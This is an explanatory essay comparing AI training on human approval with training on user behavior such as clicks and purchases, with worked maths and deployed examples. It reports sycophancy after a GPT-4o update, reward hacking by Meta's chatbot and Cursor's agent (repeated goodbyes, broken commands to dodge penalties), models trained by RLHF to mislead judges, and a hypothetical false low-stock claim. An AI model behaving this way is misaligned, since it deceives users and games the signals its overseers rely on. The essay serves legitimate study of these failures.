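# Training AI on changes in human behavior instead of human judgments of outputs

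## Rewarding what people approve and rewarding what they do

Training on human feedback is the stage of AI development that uses people's reactions to a model's outputs to determine which outputs the model will produce more often. These reactions can be verdicts, such as picking the better of two answers or pressing a thumbs-up, or actions people take after seeing an output, such as clicking a link, buying something, coming back the next day, or taking the advice. Chatbot makers have relied mainly on verdicts. Advertising systems and recommender systems (which pick the next video or post) learn from actions, as do some newer language models that sell products or keep people company. An output can lead someone to act for good or bad reasons, and the record of the action doesn't distinguish between them.

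### Policies, rewards and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. It needs a policy, which is a rule that turns a situation into an action, and a reward, which is a number that scores the action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random. The training algorithm then makes the choices that led to reward more likely. After many rounds the policy has learned, without anyone programming the rule, to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone.

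With a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually a whole response. Unlike a thermostat's action, an answer to a question has no obvious reward, so developers get one from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model toward the responses that score well. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, Lambert gives figures of 33,000 prompts for the comparison data and 31,000 for the final step.

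The reward model gives each response a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out compactly, is

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. To fit the scores, developers minimize −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. If the model scores one response a point higher than the other, this loss is about 0.31 when the rater prefers that response and about 1.31 when the rater prefers the other. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores closer together.

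The reward model then replaces human raters, who could never read everything the policy produces during training. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average of r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because r only estimates what raters like, and a policy that moves far enough from the starting model will produce responses that score well for reasons unrelated to what raters like.

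### A verdict or an act

An approval reward is a training signal from someone's judgment of an output, while a behavioral reward comes from what people do after an output. The algorithm treats them identically because it uses only a prompt, a response and a number.

A customer whose headphones still work might ask a shop's chat assistant whether to buy a new pair. One possible answer explains that the new model adds little besides noise cancelling, so someone who listens in a quiet room can keep the old pair. Another says that the discount ends at midnight and that most owners of the old model have already switched. With an approval reward, a rater reads both answers and picks one. With a behavioral reward, the shop logs whether the customer buys, so the first answer may be excellent advice and still get a reward of zero because the customer followed it. An approval reward doesn't guarantee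 good advice either, since a rater who knows little about headphones may pick the second answer if it sounds warm and confident.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) studies one such assistant, a sales agent that its developers trained on commercial conversations. The paper states that "selling is a distinct task from answering." A salesperson has to draw out needs, recommend, deal with objections and propose a next step, while the customer may resist. A site owner wants to know how much the agent changes revenue per visitor. An output's uplift is the change it causes in the probability of an act, compared with no output. A record of purchases alone does not reveal uplift, because many customers would have bought anyway.

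There is a decent argument for learning from what people do, because raters only imagine a situation, while users have something at stake and find out whether the answer worked. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes a coding agent from the company Cursor that is updated as often as every five hours on signals from its users. They point out that it is easy to simulate a computer for the agent to practice on but hard to simulate the person using it. In randomized comparisons of two versions on live users (A/B tests), training this way raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The argument depends mostly on that condition. A programmer can run the code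 to see whether it works, but the headphone customer has no comparable way to test the claim that everyone else has switched.

### Where real signals fall

Most of the signals that companies collect sit somewhere between a considered verdict and a bare act.

| Signal | What the record shows | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater's comparison | Which of two answers a contractor thinks better | Approval |
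| Thumbs-up | A user's verdict on one answer | Approval |
| Accepted code edit | A programmer saw a suggested edit and took it | Between the two: an act that expresses a verdict |
| Return the next day | The user opened the product again | Behavioral |
| Click | The user followed a link or an ad | Behavioral |
| Purchase | The user paid | Behavioral |
| Advice followed | The user did what the answer recommended | Behavioral |

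A thumbs-up is a judgment, because the user who presses it is evaluating the answer. It is the signal people most often misclassify, since it comes from live users of a commercial product, in the same stream of data as clicks and visits, and so looks like behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that the changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) in check. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Because this well-known failure involved a reward for approval, it would be a mistake to treat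 it as evidence about rewarding clicks or purchases.

An accepted edit is harder to classify as approval or behavior, because a programmer who accepts an edit has normally just decided that it is right. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next change. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy is to show nothing when p is lower. After training with a more elaborate version of this reward, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

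Behavior can also be used to predict people's judgments. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers used signals such as mouse movements and gaze to predict which of two answers users would say they preferred. Reward models that saw only the text of the question and answers reached an accuracy of around 0.55, barely better than chance, and the behavioral signals carried more weight than answer length, which is usually a strong predictor. A reward built this way is closer to approval because it predicts a judgment, even though the data are about behavior. Conversely, a judgment can be chosen as a reward partly because of its connection to behavior. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a team working on Meta's AI assistant compared how well each feedback button went with users still being active in their second week, and chose to train on "Love"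 reactions, which had the strongest link.

Production systems also mix the two in less visible ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses, as in ordinary RLHF, but ranked them by how engaging they were. Other models predicted what users would do, such as continuing the chat within ten minutes. The company tested each new version against the current one in a week-long A/B test with two measures, the share of days on which users engaged at all and how much those who engaged did so. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch did better, with gains of up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. So even when the training reward is mostly approval, a company that uses A/B tests to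 decide what to ship is also selecting models by their effect on user behavior.

Nie and colleagues used the models of user behavior and user reactions only to help choose training examples, not to steer reinforcement learning directly. They had found, among other things, that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model predicting thumbs-ups learns to favor flattery. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), developers of the companion app Chai trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or ask for a different reply. Choosing replies by both predictions raised thirty-day retention by about 30% compared with using no reward model. Retention doesn't measure whether users were glad they came back.

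The acts at the far end express hardly any judgment of the output. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) calls each click or non-click on an ad "a small piece of human feedback", which is a fair description of the method, although a person who clicks on an ad has not graded it.

### What counts as manipulation

The worry about behavioral rewards is that they favor manipulation, which has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions by four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

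A system has an incentive for a behavior when that behavior increases its reward in training. If the shop rewards purchases, the system has an incentive for anything that makes customers buy, including false deadlines. If the shop rewards approval, the incentive is for anything that wins over raters, such as an authoritative tone on a wrong answer. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because training may never produce the behavior. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, because a model can learn manipulative habits by imitating its training text.

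Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective, and they stress that this doesn't imply the system has a mind or moral status. There is no accepted way to measure intent. But without the intent criterion, a harmful trick that a system uses once at random would count as manipulation just as much as one it uses reliably.

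Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. A customer may not know what the assistant's reward is, or may not even know that they are talking to an assistant. The second case is plausible. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), a paper on sales agents whose training includes a reward for closing the sale, lists among its successes a 6.82% relative gain in the sales rate and a 27.35% drop in the "identity detection rate", presumably the rate at which customers noticed that they were talking to a machine.

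Carroll and colleagues discuss one account of harm in which an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this account requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which is hard because people also change their minds without AI. Apparent manipulation also isn't always clearly harmful. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form raises registrations because people tend to keep the default, and many people consider that good.

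Of the four, covertness best distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. For Carroll and colleagues, a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and one who knows but does not assent is being coerced. Suppose the assistant tells the headphone customer that the manufacturer has recalled the old model over a battery fault, and links to the notice. The customer reads it and buys. The influence is strong and the shop profits, but the customer can see what the assistant is doing, check the evidence and decide. By contrast, a countdown clock that restarts for every visitor works only on customers who don't know it restarts, yet a purchase earns the same reward of 1 in both cases.

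Manipulation, at its core, is influence that is covert or that bypasses a person's judgment. Persuading someone with good evidence is not manipulation, even when it changes what they do. But true statements can still be used to manipulate, as when someone keeps a friend off a plane by listing real, recent crashes. Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking give smokers no new information, yet few people would call them clearly manipulative.

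### Barnes on cheap signals for persuasion

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because a training signal for it is so easy to get. A company can run A/B tests on ads and short conversations, or it can pay people to chat with a model and then ask them for their opinions. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats.

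The opinion question measures what a chat did to the participant, so it is more like a purchase than a thumbs-up. It involves a paid person and a questionnaire, as an approval reward does, but a participant who reports an opinion about tax policy after a chat is not grading the chat. Barnes saw a weakness in it too. People do not always believe what they say they believe, and a professed belief can be mostly a signal of belonging to a group. Such beliefs are probably easier to change than the ones that guide action, and matter less. A model trained on the opinion question might therefore get good at changing what people say while barely changing what they do. Follow-up surveys, or records of how people use a product over months, would better measure the beliefs that guide action, but would cost more.

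Barnes's essay says the evidence that existing persuasion techniques work is mixed, argues that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, and rates the danger from AI persuasion at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard failures to control AI. Its advice to AI companies still includes "Avoid finetuning models to naive customer feedback." Barnes expected such feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and confirm what they already think, even if nobody intended them to be persuasive. The warning applies to approval as well as behavior, because people can say in seconds whether an explanation persuaded them, but checking whether it was correct requires an expert.

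## How clicks and purchases become a training signal

Companies that run ads, shops or chat apps already log what people do after each output. To turn those logs into a training signal, a company has to separate the effect of the output from everything else that affects behavior, fit a reward model to that effect, and train the policy against the reward model. It then releases the new policy, whose outputs produce the next batch of logs. Recommender systems use similar logs to rank posts that already exist, and researchers sometimes replace the live audience with simulated users. Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks on Facebook ads and which is the best-documented case of a language model trained this way to write new text for real people.

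### From ad clicks to preference pairs

AdLlama suggests variations of ad text that an advertiser writes. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five texts for one ad. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a model that was trained to imitate a set of rewritten ads and was not trained on clicks.

An ad's click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, depends on the picture, the audience and the product as well as the words. A restaurant ad may get more clicks than an apartment ad regardless of how well each is written. Meta could isolate the effect of the words because an older tool let advertisers run several of their own texts in an otherwise identical ad. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of these texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000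 views each, which left about 7 million pairs.

The pairing removes most, but perhaps not all, of the confounding. The older tool looks for the best-performing text while the ad runs, so the two texts in a pair may have reached slightly different mixes of people.

From here on, the method is ordinary RLHF with clicks in place of raters' judgments. The team also tried a reward model that predicted click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The model trained on pairs picked the text with more clicks in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of its error is probably due to noise in the labels. If two texts had long-run click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each got 2,000 views, the worse text would get the higher rate by chance about 36% of the time. Even a perfect judge of the texts would therefore match the label in only about 64%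 of such pairs.

### What the policy maximizes

Meta then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps. The model rewrote ads, the reward model scored the results, and PPO adjusted the model to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y),

where x is the advertiser's original text, y is the rewritten text, r is the reward model's score, and β and α are weights that the developers choose. The last term is there because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

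KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training writes the text y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model writes it. For a given prompt,

KL = sum over all texts y of π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

This is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model concentrates on texts that the starting model would rarely write. If we ignore length, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one.

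Suppose the starting model puts "ends tonight" in 20% of its ads, and the reward model scores those ads one point higher than the rest. With a heavy penalty (β = 2), the best policy uses the phrase in 29% of ads. With β = 0.5 it uses the phrase in 65%, and with β = 0.1 in nearly all. If a phrase that the starting model writes in one in a million ads earned the same extra point, it would still appear in only about seven in a million at β = 0.5.

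The KL penalty keeps the model's writing close to normal. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for search ads at the Chinese company Baidu and gives fluency as the reason for the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a text is true. "Ends tonight" gets the same penalty whether the offer ends tonight or runs all month, and that penalty is small because the phrase is so common in ads.

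Even with both penalties, Meta's developers found that after a certain number of training steps the score kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive, because the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. They therefore chose an earlier version, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human comparisons. Human judgments of the text served only as a check on a model that had learned from clicks.

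### The Facebook test

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024, randomly giving each one suggestions from either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Jiang and colleagues report that the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The p-value was 0.0296, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. Dividing total clicks by total views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gave a larger gap, with 3.0% for the imitation model and 3.4% for AdLlama.

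Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8), while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. However, some of the 6.7% in the main result could come from the larger number of texts rather than better writing, because Facebook's delivery system favors the texts that perform best and may have found better ones with more to choose from.

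AdLlama was trained in a single offline round, using clicks on old human-written ads and never clicks on ads it wrote itself. None of its text ran unless an advertiser selected it. Advertisers probably rejected suggestions that would embarrass their business, but they had less reason to reject an exaggeration that sells. Clicks served as a proxy for purchases, which are a much noisier signal because they are so rare per view.

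The reported outcomes are clicks, views, ads and variations. They don't include deception or regret, so we can't tell from the test whether the extra clicks came from clearer ads or more misleading ones. A click counted as a success even if the ad made a false promise and the viewer left the page annoyed.

### Uplift

Rewarding behavior amounts to rewarding change in behavior, even when nobody measures the change. As a formula, an output's uplift is

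P(act | person, output) − P(act | person, no output).

Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of buying if a shop's AI assistant says nothing. One reply raises the chance to 15% and another raises it to 30%, so their uplifts are 5 and 20 percentage points. The 10% baseline is the same for both replies because it is the customer's chance of buying without a reply. For one person at one moment, the reply with the highest purchase probability therefore also has the highest uplift.

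Common training methods discard such constants. Wang and colleagues at Baidu and Nie and colleagues at Meta both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy generates several outputs for the same prompt (five at Baidu), and the algorithm compares each output's reward with the group's average. If a customer was going to buy anyway, all five rewards are high, and the comparison cancels that out, leaving only the part that the wording adds.

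When the system also chooses whom to message, the choice with the highest purchase probability may not be the one with the highest uplift. For example, a message might raise a loyal customer's chance of buying from 90% to 91%, and a wavering customer's from 10% to 30%. If the system can send only one message and is rewarded for every purchase that follows a message, it maximizes its expected reward by messaging the loyal customer (0.91 instead of 0.30). But across both customers, the shop can expect 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 purchases if the system messages the wavering customer, and only 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 if it messages the loyal one.

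Marketers have long known that a purchase after a message doesn't show that the message caused it. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) gives the example of a mailing sent to the people most likely to buy. Some of them would have bought anyway, and the mailing annoys others who were about to buy. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists the four standard groups: "sure things" buy with or without contact, "lost causes" never buy, "do-not-disturbs" buy unless someone contacts them, and "persuadables" buy only after contact. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the message, so companies estimate the message's effect, or uplift, by comparing people who received it with a control group who did not.

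Payment rules can reward the wrong choice even when everyone understands the difference. As *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) explains, advertisers pay the companies that buy ad space for them a fixed sum per sale credited to an ad. Such a company will bid more to reach someone whose chance of buying rises from 70% to 80% with the ad than someone whose chance rises from 0% to 20%. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) compared this strategy with bidding by uplift on live ads. Compared with showing no ads, bidding by purchase probability increased one advertiser's customer actions by 11.2%, and bidding by uplift increased them by 28.7% on the same budget.

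*SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads, which affects whom a company's sales specialists contact. Its developers update it every month on the previous month's conversions. Its 160-day live test covered 16.5 million leads, of whom about 1.5% converted. A system trained on such conversions can do well by finding people who were about to sign up anyway.

That mistake wastes the company's money but is fairly harmless to customers. Correcting it makes the system more useful to the company, but also makes it target the people whose behavior is easiest to change. Some of them lack information, and a message that supplies it helps them. Others are easy to pressure, and an uplift estimate does not distinguish between the two groups.

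### Other deployed systems

Developers have described at least nine deployed systems that use people's reactions in this way, although in three of them the reaction is closer to a judgment of the output than to an action such as a click or purchase.

| System | Source | What earns the reward | How the signal changes the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's companion chatbots | *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* | The user keeps chatting or does not ask for another reply | Selects among candidate replies |
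| Facebook ad texts | Jiang and colleagues | More clicks than another text in the same ad | One round of training |
| Meta's AI assistant | *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | A "Love" reaction (closer to a verdict) | Training, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety |
| Cursor's code suggestions | Jackson and colleagues | An accepted suggestion (closer to a verdict) | Training steps 1.5 to 2 hours apart |
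| Cursor's coding agent | Jackson and colleagues | Programmers' responses to its work | New version as often as every five hours |
| Meta's AI characters | Nie and colleagues | Annotators' rankings by engagement (closer to a verdict) | 15 versions; predicted user behavior only helps select training examples |
| Baidu search ads | Wang and colleagues | Predicted conversions, plus quality and variety | Training on all the rewards together |
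| Javo sales agent | *Selling in the Wild* | The customer moves toward a purchase, booking or inquiry | Training that ended before the live test |
| Sales lead ranking | *SalesLoop* | The lead converts within 30 days | Monthly update |

Chai's system, from 2023, is the oldest of these. It used a reward model fitted to up to 24 million labels to choose among candidate replies, but did not train the chatbot itself on behavior. Choosing replies this way lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. The last reply before the user leaves is therefore labeled a failure, even if the user left because dinner was ready. With millions of examples, these errors partly average out, but only if they are unrelated to what the chatbot wrote.

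A model trained to earn user reactions can learn to produce whatever tends to accompany them. Meta's users gave a "Love" reaction, a heart, to only about 0.1% of messages, often while closing a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training reinforced it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the model with the heaviest weight on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. In a live test, that model received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A model with a third of the weight received 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness, without the repeated goodbyes.

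Gaps in the logs can do similar damage. Cursor's developers at first discarded any case in which the coding agent issued an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues found that the agent had learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures never counted against it. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer questions, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers corrected both problems in the reward.

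Frequent redeployment makes such errors easier to catch and keeps the training data current. Jackson and colleagues explain that, in the method behind Cursor's code suggestions, the estimate of how to improve a model is valid only for outputs that the current model produced, so each update makes the existing data out of date. Nie and colleagues measured the benefit of fresh data by training the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. The fresh prompts increased engagement per active user by 10.6%.

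The reward model can misjudge engagement between releases, as it did with their twelfth version. On prompts from real users, it scored that version's responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, far more than usual, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning sign. A loop like this corrects the reward model whenever it misjudges engagement, but it would not correct a version that engages people by misleading them, because that version would pass the live test.

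The Baidu system shows most clearly what a conversion reward does without other rewards to balance it. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or similar act after a click. Wang and colleagues added rewards one at a time and compared the models at the same point in training. With rewards for length and format only, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128% of views. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450%, but the score for correctness, relevance and compliance with ad rules fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and the ads became more repetitive. When they also rewarded variety, and then correctness, relevance and compliance, that score rose to 0.94 and the predicted conversion rate fell to 0.184%.

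The experiment shows that rewarding conversions alone made the ads less accurate and less relevant, and that the developers had to reward these qualities separately. It doesn't establish that false ads sell better. The conversion rates in this comparison are a model's predictions, so part of the lost gain may never have been real, and about half of the drop came with the reward for variety. The full system, with finer penalties for overused and forbidden phrases, raised actual conversions by 9.19% over Baidu's older model. An imitation model without reinforcement learning had already raised them by 5.25%.

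The Javo sales agent comes closest to training on sales conversations themselves. *Selling in the Wild* describes 190,000 pairs of salespeople's messages from conversations at matching stages. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Matching by stage avoids comparing a customer who is ready to pay with one who has just arrived, but it is weaker than a randomized comparison because customers at the same stage can still differ in ways the transcript doesn't show. Another 34,000 examples taught the agent not to invent discounts or product claims.

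From May to September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different versions of the site. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, which is a direct measurement of uplift. The study also checked for several harms that the Facebook test left out. The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without it, and complaints were no more common. Auditors found banned pressure tactics, such as false urgency, in 0.01% of the agent's messages.

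These figures are reassuring, with some reservations. The company had instructed the agent not to use such tactics and ran a filter against them, so we can't tell from the result what the sales reward alone would produce. The company's founder and chief executive wrote the study and claims no independent review of its statistics. Sites also earned 10.0% more revenue per visitor with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% more than with an agent built on a general-purpose model. Together these results imply that sites earned about 6% less with the general-purpose agent than with no agent, which is odd given that only about 8% of visitors wrote to either agent.

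A shop can also train its assistant without rewarding sales. *E-GenRM* (2026) describes a shopping agent that handles more than 100,000 queries a day on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. Its developers trained it on a reward model's judgments of how good its answers were. In a 14-day live test, the share of satisfied users rose by 2.33 percentage points, and the share of conversations in which the agent gave effective help rose by 1.39 points.

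## How the two rewards differ in the manipulation they favor

Both rewards favor outputs that influence people, because both depend on how someone reacts. Carroll and colleagues formalize this with causal influence diagrams, which chart what affects what between a system's output and its reward. If a path from the output to the reward runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs. With an approval reward, the path runs through someone's judgment of the output, while with a behavioral reward it runs through a belief, an emotion or a habit, and then through an act.

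Both rewards can favor manipulation because both depend on how an output affects a person's mind. An output earns approval only if it leaves someone thinking it was good, but it can earn a behavioral reward just by getting the person to do the rewarded act. The person's opinion of the output then matters only if it changes what they do.

Training against a stored reward model doesn't remove either path to manipulation, because the reward model has learned what earlier people liked or did. The strength of the incentive also depends on how easily the outputs influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system will often have an incentive to influence people if it can do so easily, but probably won't if its outputs hardly affect anyone.

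### A worked example with headphones

Suppose the shop in the headphone example has 200 pairs of the new model in stock. The assistant can give an honest reply, or it can falsely add that only two are left. The table uses invented figures.

| What earns the reward | Honest reply | "Only two left" | Reply that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from judges who know the stock | 80% | 30% | Honest |
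| Approval from judges who don't know the stock | 80% | 85% | False |
| Purchases | 10% | 16% | False |
| Purchases that customers keep | 9.5% | 8% | Honest |

The last row assumes that customers return 5% of their purchases after the honest reply and 50% after the false one.

Either reward can favor honesty or the lie about low stock. Judges who can check the stock rate the lie lower than the honest answer, while those who can't rate it slightly higher because a warning about low stock seems considerate. Rewarding purchases also favors the lie, unless the shop subtracts purchases that customers regret. In this example, whether the truth about the stock affects the reward matters more than whether the reward is based on approval or behavior.

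This protection depends on how many customers return their purchases, though. If they returned only 30% of the purchases that followed the lie, the shop would keep 11.2% instead of 8%, and lying would again do better than honesty. The two break even at a return rate of about 41%. Customers who never find out about the other 198 pairs have less reason to return anything, and an assistant that also handled returns could earn more by talking people out of them.

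The size of the margin also affects how much training changes the rate of lying. Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, training on informed approval would reduce the lie to fewer than one in 20,000 replies. Training on kept purchases, which favor honesty only weakly, would still leave the lie in 43% of replies, and training on plain purchases would raise it to 77%. A different β would change these shares but not their order.

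### Four differences between the signals

There are four plausible reasons to expect behavioral rewards to favor manipulation more strongly than approval does. Most apply to only some approval signals, so it helps to compare four signals instead of two.

| | Hired rater's comparison | User's thumbs-up | Purchase | Purchase kept for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signal come from the person the output is meant for? | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
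| Can an objection to the method lower the reward? | Yes, if the rater notices the method | Yes, if the user notices the method | Only if it stops the purchase | Only if it stops the purchase or leads to a return |
| Can the model tailor its tactics to the person who supplies the signal? | Rarely | Yes, if it has information about the user | Yes, if it has information about the customer | Yes, if it has information about the customer |
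| Does the signal reflect consequences? | Those the rater can check or foresee | Those the user has seen so far | Hardly any | Those that show up within a month |

A hired rater usually reads a reply to someone else's question, so flattery aimed at the user doesn't flatter the rater, and pressure to buy something has little effect on them. A user who presses thumbs-up is rating a reply addressed to them, so both can influence the rating. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that judgments from people who wrote the prompt themselves produce more sycophantic models than judgments from independent raters. They reason that raters favor answers that match their own beliefs, and that the person who wrote a prompt containing a mistaken belief is most likely to hold that belief.

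Some indirect evidence fits this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much the responses in three public collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, this gap was +23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers in a study of diverse values. The two collections also differ in their questions, responses and instructions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from people judging their own conversations.

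Approval and behavior rewards differ most clearly when people notice a tactic and dislike it. A rater who recognizes a countdown clock as pressure can pick the other reply. A customer who recognizes it may resent it but still buy in case the offer really does end, and the purchase earns the full reward. Rewarding purchases can therefore favor open pressure as well as hidden tricks, whereas rewarding approval tends to filter out tactics the judge notices and dislikes.

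False claims that the judge can't check can still win approval, and so can flattery, which many people enjoy. So approval does protect people, but it protects them least against covert influence, the most typical form of manipulation.

Whether a model can tailor its tactics to individual people depends more on the product than on the kind of reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that hired annotators are harder to game than users because the model normally knows nothing about the annotator, so training can favor only tactics that work on annotators on average. A model talking with users can pick up cues about who is easy to sway and treat those users differently, as theirs did with simulated users.

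This argument applies to a user's thumbs-up as much as to a purchase. It also applies to annotators who chat with the model themselves, because they reveal things about themselves in the conversation. Conversely, a model can learn from behavior without being able to tailor its output to individuals. Meta's AdLlama learned from clicks, but it rewrote an advertiser's text for a whole audience rather than for a particular viewer.

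Models already adjust to what they know about a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often 14 models validated a claim they should have corrected. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the question raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The experiment used synthetic users and no training, so it shows only that models already have a tendency that a reward for users' reactions could strengthen.

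When a signal is collected matters more than whether it measures approval or behavior. Behavior can also reflect appearances rather than consequences, since people click on an ad before they have seen what is behind it and buy headphones before hearing them. A rater with an hour and a stock list may know more about the consequences of a reply than the customer does. A purchase that the customer keeps, or a code edit that stays in the codebase, is more informative because the person has had time to discover problems. Developers can get some of the same benefit from approval by asking people to judge the output later.

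### Approval from people who cannot check

The best-known experiment on the weakness of approval as a reward is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers when correct ones are hard to recognize. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve algorithmic problems.

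For the reading task, they trained one model with a reward model fitted to people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate human judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward correlated with people's judgments almost as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

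Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They could see the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after training |
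|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

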